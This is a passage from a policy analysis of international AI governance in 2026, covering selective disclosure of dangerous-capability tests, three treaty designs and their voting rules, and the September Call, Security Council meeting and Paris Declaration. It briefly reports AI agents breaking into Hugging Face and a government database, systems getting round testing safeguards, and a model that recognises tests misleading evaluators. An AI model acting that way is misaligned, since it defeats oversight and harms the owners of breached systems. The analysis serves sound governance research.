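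The Panel's account of Claude Mythos shows the problem with relying on what companies publish. The Panel reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. It also reports that the success rate on a test of reproducing known security flaws rose to 83.1%, from 66.6% for earlier models. The only sources it cites for what the model did are Anthropic's announcement and an article from Mozilla, which had used the model on Firefox. Both may be accurate, since Mozilla knows what it repaired and Anthropic had little reason to advertise a danger that didn't exist. But a company that wanted to hide a frightening result would not have published it.

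Selective publication can mislead even a careful panel. Suppose that developers test ten models to see whether they help novices make a biological weapon, and find that four give substantial help and six give little. The developers publish all six reassuring studies but only one of the four alarming ones. From these seven studies, the Panel might conclude that about 14% of such models are dangerous, when the true figure is 40%. Reading more closely wouldn't correct the error, because all seven studies may be sound and the Panel would still need to know that three others existed.

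Even if the Panel had every test result, it could not yet say with an IPCC author's confidence that a catastrophe was "very likely" or "unlikely". Climate scientists can compare their models with a long record of temperatures, which helps them attach probabilities to their findings. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is harder for AI. Engineers can estimate the chance of a nuclear accident by listing the ways parts of a reactor might fail and combining the probabilities. A frontier model has so many uses that nobody can draw up a comparable list, and experts have not agreed on the best alternative.

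### Ways to give the Panel more evidence

AI developers could publicly register each major study of a dangerous ability before they know the result. Medical researchers once had the same trouble with unpublished drug trials, and since 2005 leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. In the example of the ten models, the Panel would see that three results were missing and could ask why. An entry need only name the general subject and the method, so the register would reveal no dangerous details. Companies test models constantly during training, so the register would have to be limited to the studies they use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company could still leave a study out, and perhaps only an auditor or a whistleblower would notice.

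The 2023 proposal by Mustafa Suleyman and others for an AI panel relied on companies to share information in confidence. This would create a problem under the UN Panel's procedures. If three members read a secret report on biological tests, the other 37 have to sign off on a conclusion they can't check. If all 40 read it, a leak becomes more likely, and American officials are unlikely to let American companies show such a report to scientists from China, Russia and Iran, even though the members serve as individuals.

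A small group could still judge whether a company's published summary fairly represents the full results. It could answer yes or no and explain why in general terms, without naming a pathogen. That would make publishing a misleading summary much riskier for a company. But participation would be voluntary, and the companies with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to decline.

The General Assembly can't require companies to answer the Panel's requests for data, because its resolutions don't bind them. Individual countries would have to pass laws requiring it. The most important would be the United States, which voted against the Panel's membership. The EU can already demand documents from any developer that sells a frontier model there, but its confidentiality rules would limit what it could pass on to the Panel.

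The members could begin with a weaker version that needs no new law. The resolution doesn't forbid them from sending every frontier developer the same questions and publishing the answers, along with the names of any that refused to answer. Governments could then see where evidence was missing and why. A company that ignored the questions would suffer some embarrassment at most, so this would work best with developers that want a reputation for openness.

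Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, think that progress in assessing AI risk will depend partly on independent evaluation and "transparent and tiered disclosure". Under one possible scheme, the public would learn the result and the kind of test, the Panel would also get the methods and scores, and only a state institute would see records that named pathogens. The Panel could then explain why two institutes disagreed without holding anything that would help someone make a weapon. Someone would have to decide which details belong in which tier, and if the developer decided, it could label an embarrassing result as dangerous to keep it from the public.

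A register and a published list of questions are the best places to start, because they need less trust between governments and would show which evidence is missing. The Panel could also point out gaps that state institutes might fill with their own tests. All of this would need some cooperation from developers, either voluntary or required by national law.

### What a panel could do with the example finding

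Suppose the company in country A makes the finding about biological weapons and publishes it in a system card in August. The members of the UN Panel can read the card like anyone else. If they have just finished an annual report and don't write a brief, they may not report the finding for most of a year. By then the company may have replaced the model several times.

The Panel's account could still be more useful than the card. Its members could compare the finding with other studies, explain whether the testers had switched off the safeguards, and state how sure they were. Every UN member would receive the same text. That includes country B, which hosts the computers, and the country where an outbreak might start, even if neither has its own institute. A health ministry there could use the report to argue for better disease surveillance, which would help regardless of who had made the weapon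 or which model they had used.

If the company publishes only a reassuring paragraph, the Panel will have almost nothing to review and will probably repeat that the danger is poorly understood. That would fairly summarize the published research, even though people inside the company know more.

In either case, country A would still decide what to require of the company, and country C would still decide whether to allow the sale. The Panel could tell them that the model appeared to help novices, but advising country C to ban the model would go beyond its mandate. If the people seeking the weapon belonged to a country's armed forces, the Panel could not cover the case.

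## Treaty designs that certify states or halt training

A scientific panel can report a danger, but governments can ignore it. Three published treaty designs, none of them in force, would commit governments to a response in advance. One would restrict trade with countries that regulate AI badly. Another would pause the development of any model that government testers judge too dangerous, and a third would ban large training runs regardless of test results.

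The designs differ mainly in what triggers a restriction. With an automatic trigger, the restriction begins once a measured quantity, such as training compute, passes a fixed threshold. With a discretionary trigger, someone has to judge that the danger is too great. A fixed threshold is hard to dispute, but a limit on compute treats a dangerous model and a harmless one of the same size alike. People can tell the two apart, but they can also make mistakes, delay a decision or come under pressure to change it.

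### Certifying countries instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or models. Governments would agree on minimum standards for overseeing frontier AI, and the organisation would check whether each country's laws and regulator met them. National regulators would oversee the developers and their models.

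Civil aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits governments, while national authorities license airlines. Other countries can restrict flights from a country whose authority does not meet the standards. In 2021 the American aviation regulator decided that Mexico's did not meet them. Mexican airlines kept their existing routes to the United States but could not add new ones until 2023.

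Certified countries would ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified countries. A carmaker that used a model from an uncertified country could therefore lose foreign customers. Certified countries could also refuse to export specialised chips to uncertified ones. A country might have to enforce these restrictions to keep its own certificate. Trager and colleagues point out that this requirement reverses the usual problem with sanctions, in which each government hopes that others will bear the cost. Governments would instead have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

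Only the national regulator would work with the developer, so the international organisation would not need to see the developer's secrets. That should make the plan easier for the United States and China to accept than inspections by foreigners. Countries with little expertise could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. The plan leaves out military AI, on the expectation that progress there will be slower.

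Under this design, if the organisation wrongly decided that a country's regulator was too weak, exporters throughout that country could suffer, including many that had never trained a model. But missed dangers are probably the bigger problem. A country with good laws and a well-staffed regulator could still test a model badly, and its certificate would reassure foreign buyers who had no other information.

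A powerful country could also resist a finding against it. Companies all over the world have built American models into their products, so if the United States lost its certificate, other members would have to block a large share of their own trade. They would probably look for a reason to restore the certificate, and they could easily act together because enforcement would be expensive for all of them, not just a few.

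Trager and colleagues want the board to have seats for technical experts, civil society, and countries both with and without frontier developers. They also want procedures that stop members from using the organisation for unrelated political ends, such as punishing a trade rival.

### Pausing a model that testers judge too dangerous

In 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in Time magazine. Members would halt potentially unsafe training once state evaluation institutes decided that AI had come "too close to loss of control". *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives a fuller version, which also covers misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and would ideally apply to military models.

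The institutes would first set a compute threshold to identify the models that need close attention. Thresholds in the proposals that the paper reviews range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The institutes or other public bodies would test models above the threshold several times during development, with grey-box or white-box access. They could also require a safety case, in which the developer lists the possible hazards and argues from evidence that the risk is below a set level. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the member states would have to ensure that development paused.

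The treaty does not specify a voting rule or any other procedure for that decision, and its wording leaves the burden of proof unclear. One sentence says the institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, which suggests that a model has to wait if they are unsure. But the next sentence calls for a pause only if they determine that the risk is unacceptable, so the same model could continue. Most evaluation results leave some doubt, so this difference could determine the outcome in a large share of cases.

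Scholefield and colleagues describe both sides of the debate over whether to require proof of danger or proof of safety. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that governments will need convincing evidence of danger before they stop anything. He suggests working backwards from a test that would persuade them, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted their own treaty proposals, think developers should have to show that a model is safe, as companies do in other high-risk industries. They accept that nobody can yet fully prove this, so a strict version of their rule would stop every model above the threshold.

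It is also unclear who could judge. Institutes may get the deepest access only to models from their own country, so institutes elsewhere would have to rely on a result they could not check. When the paper came out, China had no official national institute, and five organisations shared the work such an institute would do, so governments would have to agree on who represented China before counting votes.

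### How the voting rule changes the outcome

Suppose five institutes test each model. Each has an 80% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe one dangerous, and their mistakes are independent. The last column shows what happens if the institute in the developer's home country always votes against a pause.

| Votes needed for a pause | Chance of pausing a dangerous model | Chance of pausing a safe model | Chance of pausing a dangerous model if the home institute always objects |
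|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | Over 99.9% | 41% | 99.8% |
| Three of five | 94% | 0.9% | 82% |
| All five | 33% | 0.001% | 0% |

If developers submitted 20 models a year, two of them dangerous, the one-vote rule would stop about seven safe models each year. Unanimity would almost never stop a safe model but would let through more than one of the two dangerous ones. A majority rule would make each kind of mistake less than once in five years and would still work fairly well if one government protected its own company.

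In practice, the institutes' mistakes would be correlated, because they share methods and a model that recognises a test could mislead all of them in the same way. If all five always made the same mistakes, every voting rule would catch 80% of dangerous models and stop 10% of safe ones. More votes help only if the institutes test in different ways or look at different evidence.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how long the pause lasts. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), two of the most capable American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because the company turned them off after the US government's export-control order. Seven interruptions of that length a year would be a heavy burden on developers and their customers, and might soon turn governments against the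 treaty.

Scholefield and colleagues give no rule for ending a pause. The obvious approach is to let the company fix the model and resubmit it, but its chance of clearance would also depend on the voting rule. With the same five institutes, a safe model would have a 59% chance of being cleared by all five in one round and a 99% chance of being cleared by a majority. A dangerous model would have about a 6% chance of being cleared by a majority. If the company could submit it ten times unchanged, and each round were independent, the chance of at least one majority clearance would rise to about 45%. A workable treaty would therefore have to require a real change to the model, or new evidence, before each new vote.

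Governments could instead let a pause expire unless the institutes renewed it. That would protect companies from an institute that never decides, but would also reward a government that delayed the next vote. As a compromise, governments could set a deadline for the retest and keep the pause in place until the retest is done.

### Banning large training runs whatever the tests show

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. In MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty, catastrophe is "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds such an AI with present methods. The full draft, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would be led by the United States and China and would set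 these limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Developers need no approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Developers must report the run in advance, get approval and accept monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Nobody may train the model, apart from a few exceptions |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model older than the treaty | Nobody may do this, apart from a few exceptions |

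The ban's compute threshold would be a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk, and a hundredth of California's threshold. The ban would exempt work such as safety testing, medical technology and self-driving cars. People could keep using existing models.

Scher and colleagues would prefer a limit based on what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. They also want to stop training before a dangerous model exists, because once one does, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another.

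The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, because better methods would otherwise allow developers to train more capable models every year within the limit of 10²⁴ operations.

### What the inspectors could see

A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of tracking chips, monitoring training and testing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building open to continuous checks. Members would have 120 days to find and register all such groups of chips.

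A developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to show the technical body its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing. They could read sensitive material on site but not take it away. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

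This is much deeper access than METR or AISI normally gets, but little of what inspectors learned would become public. The technical body would have to pass everything it knew about compliance to the United States and China. Other members might get a summary of the test results. The body's director-general could release details if doing so might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, so a danger to thousands of people, but not to the whole species, might not qualify.

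Under this treaty, tests could lead to a pause in a monitored training run or a change in the thresholds, but a good result would not entitle a developer to exceed 10²⁴ operations.

### Vetoes in the MIRI draft

The technical body would answer to an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The Council could act only if both agreed, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

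Either country's inspectors can prevent a training run from starting by withholding approval, and the draft does not require them to give a reason. Once a run is under way, either country can veto an order to pause it. China could therefore stop an American company from starting a harmless project, and the United States could block a pause on a dangerous one that had already begun.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an alternative version with a different voting rule. Its 15-member council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. Each member has one vote, most decisions need a simple majority, and nobody has a veto.

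If tests showed that a model trained with 5 × 10²³ operations was dangerous, the director-general under either draft could immediately lower the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ as an emergency measure, but the change would expire after 30 days without the council's approval. On the two-member council, an American veto would restore the old limit even if China wanted to keep the new one. On the larger council, eight of the 15 votes would keep the new limit even if the United States objected.

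The same difference affects inspections of suspected secret sites. If an insider reported an illegal training run in the United States, the American government could veto an inspection under the MIRI draft. The larger council could send inspectors by a vote of nine to six. If the site were in Brazil, the United States and China could order an inspection under the MIRI draft, and Brazil would have no vote.

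The United States and China might refuse to join a treaty under which other countries could overrule them, even though majority voting seems better in theory. A majority also cannot force a nuclear power to allow inspections. Scher and colleagues' proposal relies partly on American and Chinese intelligence services, which would keep watching each other whatever the Council decided.

A blocked inspection could still have serious consequences. The draft allows a member with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence to take "protective actions" without the Council's prior permission. These include sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. A government that could not get inspectors into a suspicious data centre would have fewer peaceful ways to find out what was happening there.

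### The errors of a fixed limit

A limit of 10²⁴ operations would stop some harmless models. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so training either again would be illegal. Anyone can already download both, and neither has caused a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would mean losing useful abilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They think this is worthwhile because a limit set too high could be fatal.

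The treaty could also miss dangerous training runs. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest group it would leave unmonitored, would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A hidden group of 100 would need only about four months, and Scher and colleagues expect groups smaller than that to be quite difficult to find. A model trained with that much computation would be well behind today's frontier unless illegal research had made training more efficient, so hidden chips and illegal research are much more dangerous together than separately.

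Biology is a weak point too. A small model trained on specialised biological data might need fewer than 10²² operations, so its developer would not have to tell anyone. The draft treats general models of that size as harmless, but that judgment may not apply to a model built for one dangerous task.

The draft also reflects the state of AI in 2025. Scher and colleagues thought then that existing models were not obviously capable of greatly speeding up AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on stopping new training. METR's estimate that AI had roughly doubled the pace of research inside Anthropic suggests this is changing. A treaty signed now would have to control the use of existing models much more closely, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder and more intrusive.

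The halt would have no fixed end. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments wait until the science of controlling advanced AI is mature and has a record of success over several years, and until there is strong protection against misuse. They would also like any later development to take place in a globally monitored project. These conditions appear in their explanation, not in the treaty's articles. In practice, the limits would stay until both Council members agreed to raise them.

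A country could leave the treaty after giving 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making more. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to do this after deciding that the treaty no longer served its interests.

The three designs answer the main questions as follows:

| | Trager and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
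|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Arrangements under national regulators | State institutes or other public bodies | The technical body, within the compute limits |
| Who sees the results | National regulators | The institutes; no rule on wider sharing | The United States and China; others may get summaries |
| What triggers action | A judgement that a country regulates badly | A judgement that a model's risk is unacceptable | Mainly a fixed amount of compute |
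| What follows | Trade restrictions on the country | A pause in the model's development | A ban on the training run, with sanctions or force against violators |
| How it ends | The country regains its certificate | No rule | Both Council members agree to change the limits |

### Would governments sign?

Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for their treaty. A reader commenting on the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* raises the same problem for the conditional treaty. Leading powers rarely give up an advantage, as the slow progress on carbon emissions shows, and the United States and China regard each other as strategic competitors in AI. Other scholars in the review by Scholefield and colleagues do not expect a treaty soon and would rather strengthen existing groups and voluntary agreements.

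The record since 2023 supports these doubts. Trager and colleagues hoped a global summit would start the process, with agreement on the organisation's structure within six months. The Bletchley summit in November 2023 led to a scientific report but not a certifying body.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, reply that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Whether this is true depends on how likely racing is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that winning the race is worth 10 points to a country, a catastrophe is worth -100, and mutual restraint is worth 0. If racing while its rival holds back carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, the country expects to gain 5 points by racing. At 20%, it expects to lose 10, so it does better to hold back as long as its rival does too.

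If a country holds back while its rival races, it still faces much of the danger and loses its chance of winning. Even a frightened government may therefore keep racing if it can't check what its rival is doing. The argument for restraint depends on reliable verification and on both governments believing that the danger is high, and neither condition clearly holds yet.

MIRI's other reply is that the United States and China could start small. They could first promise not to use AI to attack each other's power grids and hospitals, then warn each other about large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The early steps would be useful even if no final treaty followed. MIRI's summary also argues that political will can appear suddenly after a crisis or a near miss. That is possible, but a crisis might just as easily persuade each government that it needs to get ahead of the other.

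Trager and colleagues would let a smaller group of countries begin. This could work for certification, since a group with a large enough market can put pressure on outsiders. A training ban is less suited to starting with a small group. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the ban elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

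### Making a treaty hold

Scholefield and colleagues cite research showing that treaties have worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and included ways to enforce them, which is a strong point in favour of trade restrictions. But the certification plan would be most effective against countries without frontier developers and least effective against the two countries that matter most.

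The conditional treaty relies on each government to stop its own companies. A government that wanted a model for its armed forces could accept the institutes' judgement in public and continue the work in secret. International inspectors might catch it, and Scholefield and colleagues think inspections by an international institution could reduce suspicion between governments. They do not specify a penalty for a government that is caught.

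MIRI's draft includes penalties up to military force, on the theory that a clear threat will deter cheating. Any strike would have to be proportionate and stop when the danger had passed, and the attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly. But inspectors knew less about Iran's uranium after its nuclear plants were bombed than they did before. A strike on a data centre could have a similar result if someone had already copied the model. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States could also start a war between nuclear powers, so the threat is hardly believable in the most important cases.

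Scher and colleagues mention some less violent options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large groups of chips, or make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licences. These measures would make it much harder to leave the treaty and start a race, but they would give hackers a very attractive target. Scher and colleagues also think secure controls inside chips could take another two to five years to develop.

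### Who would hold the power

The MIRI draft gives the United States and China far more control than other members. A French laboratory that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, but France would have no such power over American or Chinese laboratories. As the Council's two members, the United States and China could also amend the treaty for all members without a vote by the others. Governments would track AI researchers and might interview them about their work, and an authoritarian state could easily abuse these powers.

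Scher and colleagues answer that an unrestricted race would concentrate power even more. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. To limit abuse under the treaty, Scher and colleagues would define the inspectors' powers narrowly and make more of the process public. Their reply is fair to anyone who thinks superintelligence is close, but it does less to justify giving two countries every important vote. The 15-member council shows that a broader governing body could adopt the same limits.

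The conditional treaty spreads power among more institutes, but some of them, such as AISI and CAISI, are part of their governments. A minister who wanted to protect a favored domestic company could pressure the staff who vote. Publishing each institute's vote with a short explanation would make that pressure easier to notice without revealing dangerous details.

### The example finding under the three treaties

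Suppose the company in country A trained its model in country B, using the 10,000 chips and 90 days from the earlier calculation, and sells it in country C. Tests show that the model gives novices substantial help towards making a biological weapon.

Under certification, the finding goes to country A's regulator, which can order the company to stop selling the model or improve its safeguards. The regulator might do this within days. If the regulator does nothing, the international organisation can withdraw country A's certificate, but only after establishing that the regulator failed to meet the agreed standards. Country C would then have to block products that use AI from country A, and country B might have to stop supplying it with chips. By then, the person in the fourth country could have had months to use the model.

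Under the conditional treaty, the institutes might find the problem during training, before anyone could buy the model. If three votes out of five were enough, country A's institute could not protect the company on its own, and country A would have to make sure that development paused. But if the institutes found the problem after release, the treaty's text would require a pause only in further development. It does not require anyone to take a finished model off the market, so country C would have to use its own laws to do that.

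Under the MIRI draft, the company could not legally have trained this model. The training run used about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, 30 times the limit of 10²⁴, and would have passed that limit on the third day. Inspectors in country B should have noticed well before the run ended. But if the model predated the treaty, people could keep using it, and the draft gives the technical body no power to test it unless the company trains it further. Country C might then keep selling a model that helps novices make a biological weapon.

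## What governments and companies proposed and refused in 2026

None of the treaty designs was close to adoption in the autumn of 2026, but governments and AI companies began to negotiate in public. Twenty-two leaders issued a joint call on 21 September, and company heads addressed the UN Security Council two days later. A declaration followed in Paris on 9 November and a summit in Barbados on 23 November. Nobody at these events promised to stop a dangerous model. The United States rejected any new global structure, and China was setting up its own organisation.

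### The September Call

On 21 September, Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). By that day, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed it, and others could still do so. The United States, China, Britain, France and Japan had not signed.

The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. They asked for three things:

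- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing bodies and explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

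In the Call, the leaders asked companies for mandatory testing, but only a government can make a test mandatory, and none of the leaders promised to pass a law. The EU already requires developers to test their most capable models. Most of the other signatories have no frontier developer to regulate, though they could make testing a condition of sale.

The institution would be much weaker than the agencies modelled on the IAEA. It would hold a meeting if a model crossed a threshold. This would still be an improvement, because the Network has no procedure for alerting governments to an alarming result. A duty to meet would also make it harder for the developer's home country to keep such a result quiet. But the leaders did not specify who would set the thresholds or who would report that a model had crossed one. If they left the reporting to developers, the meeting might never happen.

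### What speakers asked of the Security Council

France held the UN Security Council's presidency in September and used it to call a meeting on frontier AI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that the subject belonged there because AI gives more people access to knowledge they could misuse in cyberattacks or in biological and chemical weapons. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

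Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Panel, asked for a common way to define and report AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Without a common definition, one country might count every agent that escapes from a test, while another counts only those that do damage. Bengio also wanted agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

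Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align and monitor them and keep them safe. This went further than his call in New Delhi in February for an organisation to coordinate regulation. His proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it would change little unless an outside body, rather than OpenAI itself, judged the evidence. Altman also asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)).

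Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A convention has banned the weapons themselves since 1975, so a ban on this use of AI should be easy to sign but would add little. The convention still has no inspectors. More ambitiously, Amodei also wanted systems that let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments, common standards for testing, and a way to notify governments of incidents that affect global security.

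Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July. He suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. With the traces from July, independent researchers could have checked OpenAI's account. But a trace may contain passwords or a working method of attack, so someone would have to remove these before sharing it. Delangue also wanted more open-source AI, to spread power beyond a few companies and countries. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this because it hosts such models.

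The three executives were asking for rules that would apply to their own companies. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, so common rules hurt it less than voluntary caution. They may also burden a small competitor more than OpenAI. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, accepted the executives' warnings. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he told the Council, according to ABC News' *For the sake of humanity, please control the AI technology we created* (2026).

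### Why Washington refused

The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI and would encourage the technology instead of reining it in (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). At the Council, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that worries about control did not justify a pause or a new global structure. He wanted allies and partners to share in the benefits of AI.

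The administration wants to keep America's lead, and most leading closed models are American, so international tests before release would mainly delay American products. It could also fear that China would sign the same rules and evade them, which is a serious objection as long as neither country can reliably check what the other is doing. The administration also distrusts bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, which was one of its objections to the UN Panel.

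But the administration accepts controls on AI when it imposes them. In June it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models. It also asked for new models to be kept from AISI, a request that became public the day after Kratsios offered allies a share in the benefits. An international institution would give other governments a say in such decisions and evidence to dispute them.

The United States also does not refuse every agreement with China, its main rival. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal between the two countries on AI incidents, so proposals to share incident reports have a better chance than proposals for a new agency.

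Gold (2026) argues in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's position contrasts even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The United States is isolated, but this may not harm it much while the governments that disagree with it keep buying American models.

### China's case for the UN, and its own organisation

China does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that every country should be free to choose its AI technology. He warned countries against "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique" and urged them to promote open-source models.

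The UN suits China because China has a veto in the Security Council and can seek support in the General Assembly from developing countries, each of which has a vote. By contrast, China has no say in the Network because it is not a member. Open-source models also suit China, because Chinese developers make the best downloadable ones. A rule requiring testers to examine models before release would particularly burden those developers, since nobody can recall weights after people have downloaded them.

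China has also set up an AI organization outside the UN. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent body based there (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Russia, Brazil and Venezuela signed, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (2026).

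China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an attempt to shape AI governance outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023 (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026), so at least in public he did not treat it as a rival.

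WAICO was still being set up in November. The standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's text of the decision (2026). Three days later a Foreign Ministry spokesman said China was the first country to do so and that the organisation had 38 founding members (the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 2026). He said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and on building skills in developing countries.

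Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years. If all the places went to WAICO's 37 other members, each would get about 27 a year. Within two years, each would have more trainees than the EU AI Office had model evaluators when enforcement began. But a general course in AI does not teach someone to test a frontier model, and the trainees would still need access to one.

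Xinhua's accounts of the agreement list safety and fairness as aims but mention no power to test models and no duty for members to share results. WAICO therefore competes with Western groups more for influence than as an evaluator. That could change if China let member states test Chinese models before release, which would give them access that AISI does not have. Countries can also support both sides. Kazakhstan is a founding member of WAICO, and its president signed the September Call.

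### What the Paris Declaration promises

On 9 November, the leaders of nine governments signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026): Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The heads of nine companies also signed it, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. Google, Meta and all Chinese developers were not among the first signatories.

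Five of the governments had also signed the September Call by 21 September. The companies had not, and their presence in Paris may explain the softer wording there.

| Subject | September Call | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before deployment | A common framework for evaluation, and compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Independent evaluators | Enough access to assess the risks | Developers' support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
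| Incidents | Shared reporting | Stronger existing arrangements; signatories see value in exploring whether a new mechanism would help |
| New institution | UN members should explore one | No proposal; existing networks can make methods and results easier to compare |

The developers further qualified their promise to support independent evaluation with the phrase "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under existing practice, the developer chooses the evaluator, decides how many days it gets and often approves what it publishes. A company could therefore honour the Declaration without giving up any of this control.

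In a firmer passage, all the signatories commit to strict compliance with national safety standards, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", and add no exceptions. But this commitment depends on national authorities to set or recognise the standards, and the most important authority for OpenAI and Anthropic, the American government, did not sign.

The signatories also agree to publish "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" in a standard format and to create a public repository. A standard format would make it much easier to see why two institutes gave the same model different scores. But the text does not define "sensitive" or specify who decides what is. The exception is obviously meant to keep dangerous biological details private, yet a company could also use it to withhold a result that would embarrass it or help a competitor.

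The exception would distort the repository even if everyone were honest. Alarming reports are the most likely to contain details that could help an attacker, so developers would withhold them more often than reassuring ones. The signatories could reduce this problem by listing the subject and date of every withheld test and asking a state institute to confirm the reason for withholding it.

Developers made a stronger promise on shutdown, committing to put in place mechanisms to stop any model within their control, including during training and internal use. This adds to the EU's AI Act, which barely covers models that a company keeps for itself. But the promise does not oblige a company to use the mechanism after any particular test result, and it cannot cover copies that other people have downloaded.

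The Declaration might also help with early warnings. Its signatories see value in sharing information about serious incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm" between companies and governments, but they have not committed to sharing it. A test showing that a model helps novices make a weapon could count as such a signal, even if no harm has occurred yet.

Governments promised whistleblowers confidential channels, and developers recognised the importance of protecting their internal researchers. OpenAI signed one month after announcing that it had fired three safety researchers. A channel to government would not have settled the dispute over those firings, which was partly about what an employee may tell METR, a private evaluator.

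President Macron said on 23 November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a "Paris Call for AI Security", apparently the same document. He wanted market access to depend on accepting its principles. That would give the text some force, but its terms are so loose that almost any developer would meet them.

### Bridgetown and the demands of smaller states

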